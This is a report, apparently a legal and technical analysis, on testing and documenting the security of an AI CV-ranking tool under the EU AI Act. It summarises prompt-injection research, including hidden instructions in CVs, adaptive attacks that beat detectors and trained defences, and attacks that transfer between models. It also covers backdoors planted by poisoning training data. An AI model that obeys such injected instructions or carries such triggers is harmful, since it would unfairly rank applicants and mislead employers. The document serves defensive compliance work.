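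Statisticians often use a 95% upper bound, which for a test with no successes is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of that result. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 1,000 attempts here, it is about 0.3%.

If an attacker makes k attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula with p set to its upper bound.

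| Tests with no success | Upper bound for one attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |

The company expects about 100 attempts a year. After 1,000 clean tests, it still can't rule out a 26% chance that at least one of those attempts will succeed. A CV-writing service with a trial account could make 1,000 attempts, and its chance of at least one success could be as high as 95%. Both figures use the upper bound, which is the highest success rate that fits the test result reasonably well. The true rate could be far lower or even zero.

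Passing every test gives little reassurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds could still be as high as 95%. To bring that limit below 5% for 1,000 attempts, the company would need about 58,000 clean tests. Software could run them, since it only has to compare scores, but the company would have to pay its model supplier for each one.

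### Attempts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die, but test attempts often aren't. If testers paste each of 20 hidden instructions into 50 CVs, they have 1,000 CVs. But if the wording decides whether an attack works, they have effectively run only 20 tests, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%. The file should therefore state the number of different instructions as well as the number of CVs.

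Results for repeated attacks can also differ greatly from the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

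This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker breaks the easy ones quickly, and attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. A 5% success rate for the ranking tool could mean that every job advertisement carries a 5% risk per attempt, or that one advertisement in twenty has no working defence. In the second case, honest applicants for that job would be unprotected despite the low average. The company should break down its results by type of job and file, and measure the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for a single attempt.

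Once somebody finds wording that works, other applicants can copy it, so the company might go two years without a successful attack and then have forty in one week.

### Attackers who adapt

The arithmetic also assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who adapts breaks this assumption on purpose, as the CV-writing service does when it switches to pale grey text. If the testers used only white text, the 1,000 clean results are no evidence of how the system handles grey text.

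Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences for language models, choosing and tuning an attack for each one. They used automated methods and also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

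Two of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of benchmark attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attacks 96%. The researchers also tested four detectors, which are separate programs that flag malicious text. Their attacks got past three detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. The automated attack beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

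A larger sample of the same fixed attacks wouldn't have revealed any of this. Testing the 2% defence against 10,000 of them would have made the margin of error tiny, but the adaptive attack would still have succeeded 96% of the time. A confidence level accounts only for chance error in sampling from a given set of attacks, and an attacker can use attacks from outside that set.

The study has limits as evidence about a recruitment tool. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also gave the attacker the detectors' confidence scores. A job applicant doesn't see those scores, although a CV-writing service posing as an employer would. They tested defences that depend mainly on how a model or detector interprets text, so their percentages don't apply to a simple filter that removes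 invisible text. The percentages would be more relevant if the company relied on the language model to ignore hidden instructions.

Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time. A company that runs only automated attacks will probably miss some that people would find. Nasr and colleagues also warn that AI models used to judge whether an attack succeeded can be wrong. Testers don't need such a judge for the ranking tool, because they can compare the score of a doctored CV with that of its clean copy.

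### What paid attackers found

Public competitions give many people a reason to adapt their attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 AI models break rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke each rule at least once. Instructions hidden in material that the model reads, the kind that matters for CVs, worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions that the attacker gave directly in a chat.

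The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100%. Since all these attacks had already worked on some model, the figures greatly overstate what an average applicant could achieve. They are a better guide to what could happen once good attacks circulate.

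*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers did not appear to be running out of ideas.

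Even the 0.5% is an average over very different scenarios. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and never in the other 24.

The success rates also depend on who took part. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and participants divided their effort unevenly between models and scenarios. Participants could also see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems fair for attackers with similar skill and patience, but more skilled attackers, or ones who can adapt to the model's replies over several turns, might do better.

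The most worrying result for the ranking tool is that an attack developed on one model can work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on the strongest ones. An applicant could practise on a strong model at home, find a wording that works, and submit a single CV. The company might limit each account to 100 uploads and calculate the risk from 100 attempts, but it can't limit or see the attempts an applicant makes at home.

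### Back doors that ordinary tests miss

Someone who has poisoned a model's training data already knows which phrase triggers the back door, so they don't need to practise on the finished tool.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the training data an attacker would have to control. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

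Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Earlier research had assumed that it depends on their percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The absolute number also mattered when the researchers gave existing models further training, even after they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If the model's developer tells the company that 99.99% of its training data is clean, the company has learned very little about back doors.

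In the further-training experiments, the poisoned models behaved normally even when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who got close would notice nothing. This makes the company's test with 500 unusual phrases much weaker than it looks. By the 3/n rule, a clean result suggests that no more than about 0.6% of such phrases trigger a back door. But the attacker won't pick a phrase at random. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the attacker needs only one of 125 trillion possible sequences to work.

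The experiments don't show that any commercial model has a back door. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a back door would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, more training on clean data gradually weakened the back door. A back door that quietly favours certain job applicants is also more complex than one that produces gibberish or switches language, and might take more poisoned documents. For the ranking tool, asking the developer how it screens its data and limiting what a poisoned model could do are probably more useful than testing another 500 phrases.

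### Better results in 2026

Resistance to hidden instructions has improved a great deal since the 2025 competition. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the competition's attacks. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Claude Mythos Preview model, a single attempt from the benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate was still near zero after 100 attempts. If this test is comparable to the one used on Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate after 100 attempts fell from 63% to near zero within months.

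Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Dziemian and colleagues offer some evidence about another developer, Google. They ran the same collection of successful attacks against two generations of its model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because the collection includes attacks that people had developed against the older one.

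A model can improve on a benchmark without improving as much against new attacks. Gray Swan shares the attacks on each developer's models with that developer. This helps the developer fix weaknesses, but its next model may then perform better against similar attacks than against unfamiliar ones. To address this, Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private and holds new competitions, aiming for quarterly updates.

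A system that resists attacks in one setting can also be vulnerable in another. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

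Results from tests of coding and operating a screen may not apply to a tool that reads CVs, so the company still has to test its own tool. When it chooses a language model, it can use figures like these to rule out weak models, and it should prefer a developer that reports results by setting and number of attempts.

### Making a bounded claim

One view is that a provider can make an honest claim about security if it states the claim's limits. Cryptographers already do this, promising only that nobody can break a code within a stated amount of computation. A file could name the attacker, the attacker's budget, the success rate, the level of confidence and the consequences of a success. This fits Article 9(8) well, because a threshold such as "no more than 2% of attempts" is hard to interpret without knowing who is attempting what.

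The company could claim that its ranking tool resists attacks by an applicant with no technical skill who copies a hidden instruction from the internet, or by a CV-writing service that knows how the filter works and has 100 attempts. These claims need different tests. The company could support the first by testing the tool on 1,000 CVs with planted instructions, as long as it collects instructions that people really use.

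To support the claim about the service, the testers have to adapt too, so their attempts are no longer independent. The company can address this by counting campaigns instead of attempts. In each campaign, a skilled tester who knows the defences gets 100 attempts and sees the score after each. The campaign succeeds if any attempt works. If 60 testers each run a campaign and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 5% per campaign. The calculation remains valid if testers learn from one attempt to the next, provided they don't share ideas.

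Sixty skilled testers would be expensive for a company with twelve employees. With ten failed campaigns, the upper bound would be 26%. That figure is uncomfortable to report, but it is more informative than "0 of 1,000 attempts succeeded", which describes the same 1,000 uploads.

The claim also depends on the testers' skill. The 5% applies to attackers like the 60 people the company hired, and no calculation can rule out a more inventive one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, only fail to prove it broken, so the testers should try as hard as they can. They also oppose artificial limits on the attacker's computing budget. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary computers can overcome in 24 hours is less secure than a good cryptographic code, which would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver.

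A recruitment tool probably doesn't need that much security against every attack. Few applicants would rent a cluster of computers to get one interview, but a service that sells thousands of CVs might. The company should therefore explain in the technical documentation why it chose its attacker budget and who could exceed it.

### Assuming that the attack works

The opposing view is that a success rate from a fixed set of tests misleads readers even when it is qualified, because they will remember "0.3%" and forget the qualifications. On this view, the provider should assume that an attack will succeed and show that it can't do much damage. Dziemian and colleagues come close to this view. They found closely related attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and concluded that better training of individual models won't be enough. They call for designs that restrict what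 an AI agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

For some harms, limiting what the system can do and what data it receives makes the attack success rate almost irrelevant. If the ranking tool has no permission to send emails, a hidden instruction can't make it invite anyone to an interview. If it scores each CV separately and the model never receives two applicants' data at once, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal another person's address or lower a rival's score. An inspector can check both limits by reading the configuration and testing them, without knowing which words an attacker would use.

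The company could test this approach by replacing the language model with a simple program that gives a score of 100 to any CV containing a hidden instruction. This would show how a completely successful attack affects a competition with 300 applicants. Recruiters read only twenty CVs in full, so one doctored CV takes one of those places, but twenty applicants using the same trick take all of them. The company might respond by having recruiters also read a random sample of the remaining CVs, or by stopping the ranking when an unusual number of scores are near the top.

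This approach is limited in recruitment because a CV has to influence its own score for the tool to be useful. The company therefore can't isolate the score from untrusted text as it can isolate an email account. The main remaining safeguard is the recruiter, and recruiters sometimes miss doctored CVs. To measure how often, the company would need to slip some into a trial and count how many the recruiters notice, so it would again rely on the statistics this approach was supposed to avoid.

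It also can't simply multiply the two failure rates. If the filter misses 1% of hidden instructions and recruiters miss 10% of doctored CVs, the combined rate would be 0.1% only if the failures were independent. An attacker who adapts will look for wording that gets past both, such as a visible sentence that looks harmless to a recruiter but still sways the model.

A file would have to record rather different things depending on which argument it rests on.

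| Subject | For a bounded claim | For a claim about limited harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, knowledge of the filter, access to scores | Anyone, since the company assumes that the attack works |
| Scale | Attempts, time and computing budget per campaign | Number of successful attacks in one competition |
| Main result | Successes out of all campaigns, with the upper bound and confidence level | What a hijacked model could still read, change or send |
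| Supporting evidence | Test instructions, number of different wordings, every failed round, rule for counting a success | Permissions, system design, results with a model that always obeys the attacker |
| Role of people | Who the testers were and whether they worked separately | How many doctored CVs recruiters caught in a trial |
| Consequences | Expected number of unfair rankings a year at the upper bound | Worst outcome for an applicant, and how the company would reverse it |
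| Known gap | Attackers who are more skilled, have more time or practise elsewhere | Harm that happens before anyone notices |

The company can't rely only on the evidence in the second column and skip attack tests, because Article 9(8) requires testing against thresholds and Article 15 requires measures to prevent attacks as well as contain them.

For attacks nobody has tried, though, limits on harm deserve more weight than test results, because nobody can confirm that sixty testers thought of every attack. An inspector can confirm a limit, such as the ranking tool being unable to send an email, in an afternoon.

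## Does the documentation stay true when the system or the attacks change?

An inspector's finding that the ranking tool can't send emails holds only for the time of the inspection. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date, but it doesn't name the events that call for an update or set a deadline. The documentation can become outdated when the provider alters the tool, when the developer of the language model replaces the model, or when somebody finds a new way to attack an unchanged tool. The Act has detailed rules for changes the provider makes but very few for new attacks.

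### When the company changes its own tool

Point 6 of Annex IV requires the provider to describe relevant changes to the system. If a change is a "substantial modification", the system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the definition reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, this is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose.

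For the ranking tool, a new assessment means the company repeats its internal check and signs a new declaration. Under the version of Article 43(4) that Osborne Clarke reproduce, it must do this even if it has stopped selling the tool and only existing customers still use it.

Security fixes fit the definition badly. Suppose the company extends its filter to catch pale grey text. The filter exists to comply with Article 15, so changing it arguably "affects" compliance, even if the change improves it. On that reading, the company would have to reassess the tool after every patch, which might lead it to delay them. Recital 128 doesn't resolve this, because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

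CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, points to a more workable test. The concept comes from general EU product law, and the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on that law, allows providers to treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. CERRE's rule of thumb is to ask whether a change calls for new protective measures because it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A filter that only blocks more attacks does none of these things, but one that sends suspicious CVs to another company for checking might, because that company would then see applicants' data.

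CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to rank existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The original security file would be of little use to the retailer, because nobody had tested what happens when a candidate holds a written instruction up to the camera. It is less clear whether milder changes would count as substantial, such as using the system for every job in the company, retraining it on the last twelve months of applications or lowering the score needed for the shortlist.

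Small updates can also add up. If 1% of hidden instructions worked at the time of the assessment and each of four updates adds 0.3 percentage points, no single update looks important, but the rate ends up at 2.2%, above the company's limit of 2%. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments covering a series of updates, and weigh them against the extra burden. The company can catch much of this gradual increase itself by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed rather than the previous one.

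CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification. That would suit the companies that supported its series of papers, among them Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the argument is still good for security patches, because a late patch leaves applicants exposed. When the paper came out in June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

### Planning a change before it happens

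A change that the provider planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) applies this rule explicitly to systems that keep learning after sale, provided the file describes the changes under point 2(f). The ranking tool doesn't learn, so its maker would have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes planned changes for any system.

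It is unclear how specific the plan must be. "We may replace the language model" would cover almost anything. But point 2(f) calls for a "detailed description" and for the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and point 2(g) extends the signed test reports to planned changes. The company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It can describe the test that the model will have to pass:

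"We may move to a newer version of the same model. Before we do, we run our 400 hidden instructions again, plus 400 new ones written by a tester who knows the filter. If more than 8 in either set raise a score by over five points, we keep the old version. This plan doesn't cover switching to a different supplier or to a model that can use outside tools."

CERRE says a "change control plan" declared in advance would probably keep an update to a medical system outside the definition, though an authority might object that the legislators meant particular changes, not a procedure for approving future ones. CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment. A broad plan means more work before sale and less afterwards, and its value depends on the quality of the test it contains.

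The company must describe planned changes in the instructions for use as well, so the employer should know that the model may change.

### One update to the language model

Suppose the model's developer replaces the version behind the ranking tool on 1 March 2028, and the company's own software stays the same. Only some of the test reports in the file are still valid.

| Record in the file | Does it still hold? | Reason |
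|---|---|---|
| The filter removes white text from PDF files | Yes | The filter runs before the model sees anything |
| A simulated model that always obeys attackers can take over only part of the shortlist | Yes | The real model wasn't part of the test |
| The tool can't send emails | Yes, after a quick check | The limit is in the company's configuration, but the new version might come with extra functions |
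| 4 of 400 hidden instructions raised a score | No | The result depended on the filter and the old model together |
| None of 500 unusual phrases moved a score much | No | The developer may have used different training data |
| A typo changed 3% of scores | No | The new model may read misspelt words differently |
| Recruiters noticed most doctored CVs in a trial | Partly | Recruiters haven't changed, but the wording that gets past the model may have |
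| The developer's own attack results | No | They describe the old version |

According to CERRE's summary, the Blue Guide doesn't require a provider to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. So the company can keep the top three rows and concentrate on the rest. It also has to correct the instructions for use if the figure of one successful instruction in a hundred has changed.

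If the company planned the update and the new version passes, the company can record the results and carry on. If it had no plan, the outcome depends on what the first assessment anticipated, according to CERRE's analysis of a vendor that swaps in a new model. An unplanned change to the ranking tool that invalidates the main attack test is hard to describe as maintenance.

The developer knows about the update from the start, but the company may not. CERRE finds that the Act largely leaves open how firms in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications, so the company needs a contractual right to be notified. Otherwise it has to detect the change itself, for example by scoring the same CVs every night. Those CVs should include doctored ones, because an update could weaken the tool's resistance to them without changing the scores of ordinary CVs. The employer depends on the company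 to tell it about the update, and no general rule requires the company to tell an authority about an update to a self-assessed tool.

The record of changes required by point 6 covers only changes "made by the provider", so it doesn't have to include this update, which the developer made. But the European Commission's text of Annex IV also requires the relevant software versions and a description of how the provider used third-party systems. If the company ignored the update, both of those entries would be wrong.

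Under Article 25, reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider stops being one. Read literally, this could transfer responsibility for the ranking tool from the company to the model developer when the developer updates its own model. That can hardly be the intention, and the company would be foolish to rely on this argument, since it chose the model, connected it and sells the tool under its own name.

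Sometimes the change happens in a system outside the product. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and a separate system uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has altered it, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. The same could happen to the ranking tool if an employer's HR software started to summarise CVs before passing them on.

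### A new attack on an unchanged tool

Now suppose nobody updates anything, but in May 2028 a researcher publishes a way to spread an instruction across several ordinary-looking sentences in a CV. The filter finds no invisible text to remove, and the recruiter sees nothing odd. The file still describes the software accurately, but its conclusion about security may be false.

The company could argue that it has no duty to test again:

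- A substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system", and there has been none.
- Article 9(8) insists on testing only before the system goes on the market.
- Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop systems so that they reach an appropriate level of security. A company that did this properly in 2027 has done what the article asks. Product law usually judges a product by the time it went on sale.
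- Point 6 of Annex IV covers changes to the system, not changes in the outside world.

The opposing argument starts with the rest of Article 15(1), which requires systems to perform consistently in their security "throughout their lifecycle". A tool that stopped 99 of every 100 hidden instructions last year and stops 40 today is not performing consistently in any ordinary sense. Paragraph 5 defines security by resistance to attackers, so a tool's security under the article depends partly on their methods. That weakens the company's possible reply that the tool behaves exactly as before and only the attackers have improved.

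Article 9(2), in the text reprinted by Eduverse, describes risk management as a continuous process that needs "regular systematic review and updating". Under point (c), the provider must also evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after sale. Point (d), however, requires new measures only for the known and reasonably foreseeable risks identified under point (a). This leaves a small gap in the wording, but it closes quickly in practice because a published attack is a known risk at the next review.

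The strongest text on this question is *Article 72*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended version. It requires monitoring that lets the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Articles 8 to 15, which implies that compliance isn't settled on the day of sale. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

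Together, these rules require the company to rewrite part of its file, because its list of known risks and its description of how people can mislead the tool are out of date. If the attack works, the warning to employers is wrong too. The duty to retest is less direct. No article requires a new test after a new attack, but the company can't reliably evaluate whether the tool still complies without trying the attack on it. The company doesn't need a new conformity assessment unless it changes the tool, and perhaps not even then if the change only strengthens the defences.

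The law requires "regular" review but sets no timetable, so that could mean once a month or once a year. A biometric system assessed by a notified body gets a certificate that lasts at most four years and can be renewed only after a reassessment. Four years is very long in this field, but the ranking tool has no certificate, and its self-signed declaration has no expiry date.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, may be firmer than the Act about when to retest. Its Clause 11.2, on "life cycle triggers", is about a page long at most and isn't in CEN-CENELEC's free sample. If the triggers are steps in the company's own work, such as a release or a change of model, a newly published attack wouldn't be one. If they include new attack methods, companies that follow the standard would have the clear instruction to retest that the Act lacks. The contents list slightly suggests the narrower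 reading, because the only heading about the "evolution of threats" is in the non-binding Annex A, but the standard's scope covers security over the whole life cycle.

### What monitoring would catch

The company can only react to the May attack if it hears about it. Article 72 requires providers to collect data "actively and systematically", from employers or other sources, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. The data must concern the performance of high-risk AI systems, but the wording isn't limited to the provider's own product. A research paper about someone else's recruitment software therefore arguably qualifies, though a company might dispute this. Reading security news is also one of the easiest ways to monitor. The Commission could specify which sources a provider should follow in its guidance on monitoring plans, due by September 2027.

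Employers must monitor the tool according to the instructions for use and inform the provider where relevant. If they have reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. An instruction such as "Tell us if more than five of the top twenty CVs contain the same sentence" would be much more likely to reveal a trick that is spreading online than a vague one such as "check for unusual results".

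Logs help to work out who was affected. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events relevant to monitoring, risks and possible substantial modifications. The ranking tool's logs should include the version of the model and the filter behind each score, or nobody will be able to tell which applicants the March update affected. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, require otherwise. If applicants start using a trick in January and the company discovers it in October, an employer that kept logs for only six months will no longer have those from the first few months.

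The duty to report serious incidents, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, applies later still. Providers must report an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. They must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it. A newly published attack is not such an incident, and neither is a doctored CV that the filter stops. Even a doctored CV that gets through may not count, because ranking a cheat above other applicants doesn't automatically breach fundamental rights law. It would be different if the trick made the tool discriminate against women or reveal other applicants' data.

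In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the first aim of reporting is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. There doesn't appear to be a final version yet. Authorities will often get no warning about hidden instructions, because the applicant who benefits won't report them and the one who loses an interview won't know about them.

The draft standard uses "incident" more broadly, for any event that could compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A company that follows it might record a blocked attack as a cybersecurity incident without having to report it under Article 73. Those internal records are probably a better early warning than the Article 73 reports.

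### Evidence with an expiry condition

The company could keep the file accurate by testing continuously. It could run its 400 hidden instructions every night and store each result with the date, model version, filter version and exact test set. If the results were machine-readable, software could mark a report as out of date as soon as the model changed. The Act already allows a machine-readable declaration of conformity and doesn't prescribe a format for test records.

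Nightly tests also cause new problems. If the company uses fresh instructions each time, a tool with a steady success rate of 1% will exceed the limit of 8 in 400 seven or eight times a year by chance alone, so staff need a rule for repeating a failed test before raising the alarm. The test reports also need signatures, and nobody will read 365 of them carefully. A monthly report, signed by someone who has read it and backed by the nightly logs, seems a sensible compromise. Nightly runs of familiar attacks also won't uncover new ones, such as the trick from May 2028.

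An assurance case deals with that problem more directly. This is a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions in between. Railway and nuclear engineers have long used such arguments for safety. The useful part here is a list of conditions under which the argument fails. For the claim that no more than two applicants a year will gain from a hidden instruction, the list might look like this:

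| The claim fails if... | How the company would notice | What it does then |
|---|---|---|
| The model is no longer the tested version | Version number in each log entry; nightly scores | Returns to the old version or repeats the attack tests |
| Somebody publishes an attack of a kind not in the tests | A named employee checks security news every week | Tries the attack within five working days |
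| More than 1% of CVs contain hidden instructions | Filter statistics from employers | Recalculates the risk and warns employers |
| Recruiters stop reading the top twenty CVs in full | Time spent on each CV, where employers agree to share it | Suspends the claim for that employer |

An ordinary file can become false even if everything in it was true when written. In this file, the company states in advance what would make it false, and an inspector can ask when someone last checked. The second row also sets the deadline that Article 9 lacks. These conditions can't catch an attack that its inventor keeps secret, and a company that wants to avoid revising the file can write conditions that never occur. There appears to be no published trial of such a file under the AI Act, so it is unknown whether inspectors would find it easier to judge.

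Automated tests cost far less than human testers. Assume that scoring a CV costs one cent. Running 400 doctored CVs and their clean copies every night then costs about €2,900 a year, which even a twelve-person company can afford. If a skilled tester charges €800 a day and the company pays for ten days after each of four model updates, that costs €32,000 a year, or 1.6% of a turnover of €2 million. Two years of this testing would cost more than the maximum fine for a company of that size, which is €60,000. An authority can also take the tool off the market, which is a more serious threat than the fine. Even so, a small firm has a reason to stay on an old model for as long as its supplier allows, because it would save on tests, though it might miss improvements in security.

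Notified bodies would have trouble assessing a file that changes every night, because they need a fixed version. They could approve the claim, the conditions and the tests, and allow the results to be updated without new approval. The certificate would then cover only a procedure, and the system's security on a particular day would depend on whether the company had followed it.

Earlier versions of the file should be kept when it is updated. If a candidate whom the tool ranked low in April 2028 complained a year later, the inspector would need the file as it stood when the candidate was ranked, with the test results for the model then in use.
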